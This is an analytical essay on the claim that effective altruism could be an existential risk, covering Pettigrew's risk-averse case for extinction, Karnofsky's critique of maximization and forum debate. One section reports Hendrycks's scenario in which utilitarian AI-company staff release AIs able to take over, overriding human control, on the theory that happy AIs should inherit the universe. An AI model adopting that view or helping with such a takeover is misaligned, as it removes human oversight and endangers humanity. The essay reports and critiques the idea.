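| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −1 trillion | −1.5 trillion |

A risk-neutral person multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. The total is about +99 trillion, nearly all of it from the long, happy future. This person should choose the Happy Future Fund, which adds about a billion years of very happy life in expectation, whereas saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of less happy life.

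For the risk-averse person, Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and gives each one this weight:

weight = R(chance of doing at least this well) − R(chance of doing better)

R is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If R(x) = x, the weights are the ordinary probabilities. Pettigrew uses R(x) = x^1.5, which is only moderately cautious. A birdwatcher with this attitude would accept seeing about 35 new species of bird for certain instead of an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

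The effect on very small chances is large. The weight of the long, happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100 million, while the weight of the miserable one rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The total becomes about −1.1 trillion. Extinction is worth almost nothing either way, so it is better than the present gamble. The cautious utilitarian should therefore give to the Quiet End Foundation.

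Pettigrew then argues that this may be the right choice even for people who don't mind risk. Suppose the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to go on, knowing that a fall would badly injure them all. Five would take the risk and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who might harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are cautious about risk, and future people will probably be too. So anyone choosing on behalf of humanity should be cautious, and may have to favor its extinction.

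Pettigrew finds that raising the chance of extinction does not change the result. It does change if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable, although slightly greater caution restores it. The chance of the miserable future matters a great deal. On Pettigrew's other assumptions, the same cautious person would switch to the Happy Future Fund if that chance were below about 1 in 24 million, instead of the 1 in 10 million Pettigrew assumes. Nobody knows the chance of a billion years of misery to within even a factor of a thousand.

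In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) object on more practical grounds that someone who fears a miserable future can work to prevent its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. They argue that, for any given reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to make good futures more likely than to make extinction more likely, however cautious one is. They also doubt that humanity could die out by choice, because too many people want children. Anyone trying to hasten extinction would probably have to use means like war or engineered disease, which could themselves make a long, miserable future more likely. They think a simpler explanation of the climbers example is that the leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent.

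Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with longtermists' theory of value or with consequentialism, and doesn't claim to have shown that anyone should work for extinction. The argument gives Shaw only limited support because it relies on caution about risk to make extinction attractive. A utilitarian who simply maximizes expected happiness would protect humanity.

### Replacing people with happy AIs

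If an AI were happier than any human, a risk-neutral utilitarian could have a reason to accept human extinction. In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026, Dan Hendrycks argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for this reason. According to his AI Frontiers page, Hendrycks edits the site and directs the Center for AI Safety, which funds the site.

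The argument starts from utilitarian impartiality, which makes no exception for humans. If AIs can feel pleasure, and can get more of it than humans do from each watt of power, then on this view the best use of every resource is to run happy AIs. Philosophers have long objected to utilitarianism by imagining such a creature, which they call a "utility monster". Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise that gives them 99.99% of resources and leaves humans 0.01%.

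Even that small share could support many people if the AIs had spread through the galaxy. But a strict maximizer who was certain that the AIs were happy would have no reason to leave it to humans, because the AIs could turn it into more happiness. A maximizer who was unsure would have a reason, because if the AIs felt nothing, a universe without humans or other animals would contain no happiness.

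Hendrycks accepts that perhaps no utilitarian at an AI company would endorse extinction, but he imagines a dilemma in which some would risk it. The public votes to keep humans in control of AI. Some utilitarian employees believe that AIs with utilitarian values would make better decisions, and that permanent human control would prevent an enormous amount of future happiness. They release AIs able to take over, knowing that humanity might not survive. As evidence that people take such ideas seriously, Hendrycks cites the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs".

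Hendrycks also reports that Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior and the universe will be better if AIs replace us. Critch estimates that about 5% accept extinction because AIs will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks cites no survey for either number, so they are best read as one well-connected researcher's impression. The 10% aren't necessarily effective altruists, or even utilitarians, since people can think AIs are morally superior for other reasons.

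Most of what is known about effective altruists suggests otherwise. In the 2024 survey, Pedersen and Moss found mild skepticism towards the claim that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds. The most common answers were "strongly disagree" and "neither agree or disagree". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), published the same day as Hendrycks's essay, reported a public warning from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, where Hendrycks sees the strongest concentration of utilitarians. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and was plainly alarmed by it. But neither a survey average nor one manager's alarm can rule out that a few people think differently.

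An EA Forum user shared the essay in a post called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* and recommended it as a fair and well-informed criticism. Several commenters disagreed. One said that effective altruists worry about extinction "almost obsessively", and that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs might feel nothing, or might suffer. The same commenter objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality only because he dislikes its implications, and argued that slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality implied for them.

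Another reply was about Eigenism, Hendrycks's preferred theory, which says people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. According to this commenter, a table in the paper on Eigenism gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. That is a good reason to doubt Hendrycks's alternative, but it is irrelevant to whether utilitarians at AI companies are dangerous.

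Shaw's main scenario requires thousands of effective altruists to unite behind one goal and become strong enough to overcome the rest of the world. The danger Hendrycks describes requires only a few people with access to a very capable AI, which would supply the power the movement lacks. That danger would be just as great if the movement were poor and divided and most effective altruists disagreed with those few people. Shaw devotes only one sentence to a similar scenario, in which a team working on AI alignment accidentally creates an AI that gives too much weight to world happiness.

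Another commenter on the forum identified an obstacle to this route too. People who want happy AIs to inherit the universe still have to solve the alignment problem, because a misaligned AI would pursue some arbitrary goal and might create no happiness at all. They therefore have as much reason as anyone to avoid building AI carelessly. But that wouldn't protect humanity from people who wrongly believed they had solved alignment, or from people who had solved it and could build the AIs they wanted.

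## How did the forum respond, and would Shaw's remedy work?

Few people on the forum responded to Shaw's essay. The EA Forum's list of contest entries shows five comments and a vote-based score of 8 points. One commenter enjoyed listening to the essay, thought it covered similar topics to Karnofsky's, and suggested that Shaw might like the more active discussion of that essay.

Karnofsky's essay, which has 533 points, was not a reply to Shaw. He had been thinking about writing something like it for a while and said the contest hadn't really inspired it. He didn't enter the contest because he was a funder of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

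Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022) that the movement welcomes criticism of its tactics, and mostly of its strategy, but treats criticism of its basic framework as a mistake. Shaw's score fits this description, but Karnofsky's doesn't, since he criticized the same foundations as Shaw. A more mundane explanation is that Karnofsky was well known and wrote concisely, while Shaw was new to the forum and posted a 32-minute read two days before the deadline, when dozens of other entries were also posted.

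The earlier entry by turchin scored only 16 points but drew 30 comments. In *Effective altruism is similar to the AI alignment problem*, turchin accuses effective altruists of inconsistency, because they give money away as if they knew what was good but think nobody can define the good well enough to program it into an AI. One commenter replied that rough principles and intuition are often enough, and that someone who could save 100 people from torture by pressing a button shouldn't wait for a proof that torture is bad. Shaw could agree, because pressing the button does one limited thing rather than remaking the world.

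### How Karnofsky's worry differs

Karnofsky used to think that critics should focus on the community, because nobody could sensibly object to doing the most good possible. He changed his mind for much the same reasons that Shaw gives. He argues that maximizing one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless it's the right thing to maximize, and that effective altruists can't define the good, measure it or agree on it. He mentions the similarity to AI alignment only in passing and never calls the movement an existential risk.

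The harms Karnofsky describes are mostly to honesty and trust. If 80% of the movement's utilitarians decided that utilitarianism supports honesty and keeping promises, and 20% decided that it doesn't, he thinks the community would be unusually deceitful. About two thirds of randomly chosen five-person teams would include at least one person from the 20%. The other 80% might then find honesty less worthwhile, since it works better where it is common. He also expects people who derive every action from a single goal to be bad friends and partners, because no formula reproduces all the habits that make someone decent.

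Shaw fears that effective altruists will unite, whereas Karnofsky fears that they will split into hostile camps. Some longtermists think the future is better the more people it contains, while others, who care most about preventing suffering, think almost the opposite. Karnofsky says that if both camps maximized without restraint, they would have to treat each other as adversaries. Shaw proposes more disagreement of this kind as the remedy.

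Karnofsky thought in 2022 that the movement mostly avoided these problems because its members were reasonable people with mixed values. They took jobs at ambitious organizations, gave an unusual amount to charity, perhaps gave up meat, and otherwise lived much as they would have anyway. So he wanted each person to hold several values, whereas Shaw wants many different maximizers to hold each other back.

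Karnofsky became less confident in this safeguard after FTX collapsed. He said he would keep most of the essay but make the part about avoiding the pitfalls less reassuring. He also raised his estimate of the harm a few bad actors could do, which is a problem for any safeguard that depends on most members being moderate.

### Could members simply maximize better?

The commenter Ardenlk, whose reply to Karnofsky scored 125 points, thought the strongest pressures on effective altruists were already towards moderation, because they want other people to like them, grew up with ordinary morality, and are afraid of being badly wrong about something when everyone else was right. But these pressures depend on who people spend time with. Another commenter, MichelJusten, pointed out that in a place like Berkeley, where much of the local movement works on AI safety, people win approval by maximizing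 harder and find it difficult to dissent.

Ardenlk also suggested that confusion about what is good might be protecting the movement. People who don't know exactly what they are aiming for hedge, choose projects that look good under many moral views, and try not to alienate anyone who might help them work it out. Ardenlk compared this to the AI researcher Stuart Russell's plan to make AI safe by keeping it unsure of its goals. This is a good answer to Shaw unless a faction becomes certain, but Shaw's essay is largely a warning about conviction.

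Other commenters thought that Karnofsky had described maximizing done badly and that the principle of maximizing was sound. Michael_PJ said that if blindly chasing short-term results makes the world worse, consequentialists have good reason to decide some other way. Michael_PJ was criticizing naive consequentialism, which means acting on one's own rough estimate of the best outcome and ignoring rules, trust and the chance of error. The philosopher Richard Chappell agreed that naive consequentialism is dangerous. But he thinks the principle is true and that casting doubt on it would be dishonest, so he preferred to teach people the practical reasons for cooperating and following good rules, as utilitarians have done since John Stuart Mill.

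Another commenter, Michael_S, added that utilitarians can see these dangers for themselves. They won't kill people for their organs, for example, because the consequences would obviously be terrible. kokotajlod replied that enough utilitarians miss the bad consequences that things would go wrong quickly. He also saw a problem with trust, because if you tell people that you keep promises only to maximize expected utility, they will wonder what you'll do when breaking one would maximize it. He thought you could either have real integrity, and so not be 100% utilitarian, or run a very convincing campaign of deception, and he had only contempt for the second option.

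Chappell replied to him in June 2025, nearly three years later, that a complete utilitarian can have genuine integrity. This seems right, since people can adopt a rule because it has good effects and then keep to it without recalculating each time. But outsiders can't easily tell someone who has done this from someone who is still calculating. ThomasW brought up a more drastic solution from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought utilitarians might need to forget they had ever believed the theory. Parfit would have had a few people keep believing it, in case the replacement became disastrous. If the public found out about this arrangement, it would probably trust utilitarians even less.

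Greater integrity would reduce the harms Karnofsky describes, but it wouldn't make a movement safe if its goal is wrong. It might make the movement more dangerous by Shaw's standards, since honest and cooperative people win allies, money and votes more easily.

### Keeping a maximizer in the sweet spot

Shaw thinks maximizers "succeed horrifically, but they fail very well". A maximizer with little power picks a worthwhile project and works at it with unusual focus, and other people stop it before it goes too far. Shaw's three remedies (disband, limit power or diversify goals) are meant to keep the movement doing this kind of focused, worthwhile work without going too far.

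Disbanding effective altruism might not help much, because wealthy donors would keep their money and beliefs but have fewer colleagues to argue with them.

Limiting the movement's power is the remedy that follows most directly from Shaw's diagnosis. Shaw suggests that the movement should give up political lobbying and set a maximum amount of funding, beyond which it would stop accepting or directing donations. This maximum would be hard to enforce, because a donor turned away by one organization could give to another or start a new one. It would also be a guess, because nobody knows how much funding is too much. Shaw also doubts that effective altruists who won political office would set aside their commitments.

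The ban on lobbying is more practical than the funding limit, because the movement's main organizations could each adopt it and outsiders could check whether they obeyed it. Forum readers were interested in the general idea. The contest entry "EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power" has 156 points, about twenty times Shaw's score. But a ban would stop effective altruists from pressing governments to prepare for pandemics or regulate dangerous technology, which is a serious drawback. Shaw gives up on limiting power rather quickly, considering how well it fits the rest of the essay.

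### Would rivals check each other?

Shaw's preferred remedy is for effective altruists to stop trying to maximize the good and start governing "a diversity of good maximizers". They would talk less about longtermism and mosquito nets, and help people do better at what they already care about, such as Catholicism or affordable housing. They would also welcome people who rely more on intuition, and fund some causes they don't consider effective.

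Shaw is unclear about who would be in charge, sometimes describing a coalition whose members restrain each other and sometimes a movement that governs the others. A governor able to restrain every maximizer would be more powerful than any of them. It would also need its own idea of the good to decide whom to help and whom to stop, so Shaw's questions about whose utopia the movement is building would apply to it too. A coalition without a governor avoids this problem but stays balanced only if no member gets far ahead. Helping everyone become more effective could upset that balance, because some groups would benefit much more than others.

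Rivals can also waste their efforts. If one camp spends $1 million on making the future population larger and another spends $1 million on making it smaller, they may achieve nothing. Charlie_Guthmann, replying to Karnofsky, recommended moral trades, in which people with different values make deals that both sides prefer. These two camps could agree to spend their combined $2 million on preventing wars instead. But Guthmann expected common ground to run out eventually, and called it "a losers mentality" to stop maximizing in order to avoid a fight, since whoever maximizes will have more influence on the world. This is a difficulty for Shaw, because if only the most conscientious groups hold back, the others will have fewer rivals.

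Even a well-balanced coalition would protect people only from some kinds of harm. Worldwide contraception bans, as in one of Shaw's scenarios, need the support of many governments, so determined opponents have many chances to block them. Rivals are much less useful against something that one group can do alone. In his reply to Michael_S, kokotajlod mentioned the unilateralist's curse: when many groups are each able to take a drastic step, the group that most overestimates its benefits may take it for everyone. Suppose each of ten independent groups has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

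1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

With fifty groups, the chance is about 40%. Shaw could reply that small groups are less capable than one large movement, so each has a much lower chance. That was a reasonable assumption about mosquito-net charities, but it fails for the AI company employees whom Dan Hendrycks worries about in AI Frontiers. Hendrycks says moral beliefs inside these companies are far from representative of the wider population. Having more Catholics on the EA Forum would do little to change that.

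Diversity does have a more modest benefit, because people with different values notice different mistakes. For this reason, one of the contest's judges objected to proposals to split the movement into longtermists and everyone else. The judge expected groupthink among longtermists to get worse if outsiders stopped asking awkward questions under posts about AI. Karnofsky, however, came to think after FTX that it was probably better to put more effort into communities for specific causes and less into effective altruism as a whole. Shaw's argument supports the judge's position, because separate communities could each become more united around a single goal.

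### What would diversity cost?

Shaw wants every large effective altruist funder to give some money to causes that fail its own test of effectiveness, or at least to loosen the test for part of its budget. Suppose a funder moves $10 million from a charity that saves a life for $5,000 to one that saves a life for $25,000. The money saves 400 people instead of 2,000, so 1,600 more people die.

Shaw would say that the change also makes a catastrophe less likely. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 5 million saves 1,600 lives in expectation, even without counting future generations. The grant is therefore worth making if it reduces the risk by more than that. But nobody could estimate such a tiny effect, and it might be zero. The funder would support more projects, but it would still choose the causes, so nobody else would gain power. Letting local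 people or a random panel of citizens choose would be closer to what Shaw wants.

The calculation also creates a puzzle for Shaw, since a funder who pays for diversity because it saves the most lives in expectation is still maximizing. When critics say that effective altruists are wrong about how to do the most good, effective altruists reply that finding such mistakes is part of effective altruism. Michael Nielsen (2022) calls this reply "EA judo" in notes published three months before Shaw's essay, and he thinks at least half of the outside criticism he has heard is open to it. Shaw's criticism is too, since Shaw asks the movement to change on the grounds that it is an existential risk, and effective altruists already want to reduce existential risk.

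Forethought takes a similar approach within longtermism. It rejects Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, which makes reducing existential risk the only priority for people who care impartially about the future. It argues that other work can also greatly improve the long-term future, so it recommends a wider range of projects while still aiming to do as much good as possible.

Judo doesn't refute Shaw, but it shows that the remedy need not involve giving up maximization in principle. The remedy depends on whether a limit would survive a calculation that went against it. Nielsen quotes Peter Singer's account of Julia Wise, an early effective altruist who used to stand in shops asking herself whether she needed ice cream as much as a poor woman needed a vaccine for her child. She and her husband then decided how much to give over the next six months and treated the rest as their own. Singer reports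 that Wise suspects being satisfied with her life makes her more useful to the world. If that were her only reason for having a budget, she would have to abandon it if being miserable made her more useful. The limit is more secure for someone who also thinks she is entitled to spend some money on herself.

Nielsen's own objection to judo is practical. Supporters of a movement can always blame its failures on good principles being applied badly, as communists and libertarians have. He thinks that if the failures keep happening, something is wrong with the principles, because a good principle has to work in practice. Karnofsky similarly argues that spreading a goal can be bad for the goal. So a utilitarian could consistently think that maximizing happiness is right and that a movement should not make it its slogan.

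### Building doubt into the goal

Moral uncertainty can also support pluralism, without requiring a coalition of rivals. On this view, people should allow for the chance that their moral views are wrong. In the discussion of Karnofsky's essay, Chappell quoted William MacAskill's view that we should have some belief in several moral views and "take a compromise between them". Guthmann thought that ordinary expected value already does this, because anyone who isn't sure that other things are worthless can give them some weight.

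But giving a view some weight doesn't guarantee it any money. Suppose a donor with $100 is choosing between the view that only global health matters and the view that only AI safety does. Each extra dollar spent on the right cause does the same amount of good. The table compares maximizing expected value with dividing the money according to how likely each view is.

| Donor's beliefs | Maximizing expected value | Dividing by likelihood |
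|---|---|---|
| 60% health, 40% AI safety, equal stakes | $100 to health | $60 to health, $40 to AI safety |
| 99% health, 1% AI safety, with stakes 1,000 times as high for AI safety | $100 to AI safety | $99 to health, $1 to AI safety |

In the first row, the donor gives nothing to the less likely view. In the second, the donor gives everything to a view they think is almost certainly false, because 1% of 1,000 is more than 99% of 1. A maximizer can therefore be unsure which view is right and still put everything into one of them.

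Dividing the money is the simplest form of bargaining between moral views, which the philosopher Michael Plant made the subject of his contest entry. The donor imagines that each view has a delegate with its own budget, and lets the delegates trade. Suppose the donor in the first row finds a pandemic project that does 0.7 units of good per dollar on either view. Spending separately, the health delegate can get 60 units and the AI delegate 40. If they pool their money to fund the project, each gets 70, so both agree. Maximizing expected value also favors the project, since 70 units is more than the 60 expected from spending everything on health.

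A commenter called wesg suggested robust optimization, a more cautious method from operations research. A planner lists all the plausible sets of weights for different goods, rather than choosing one, and picks the action whose worst result across those sets is best. This prevents a small error in the weights from causing a disaster if the true weights are on the list. As wesg admitted, the planner still has to decide which sets to list.

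Bargaining has the same weakness, because donors can't give a delegate to a view they have never thought of. They may also represent other people's views badly. A utilitarian who imagines what a Catholic would say will probably make the Catholic's views too utilitarian, and a real Catholic could correct the mistake.
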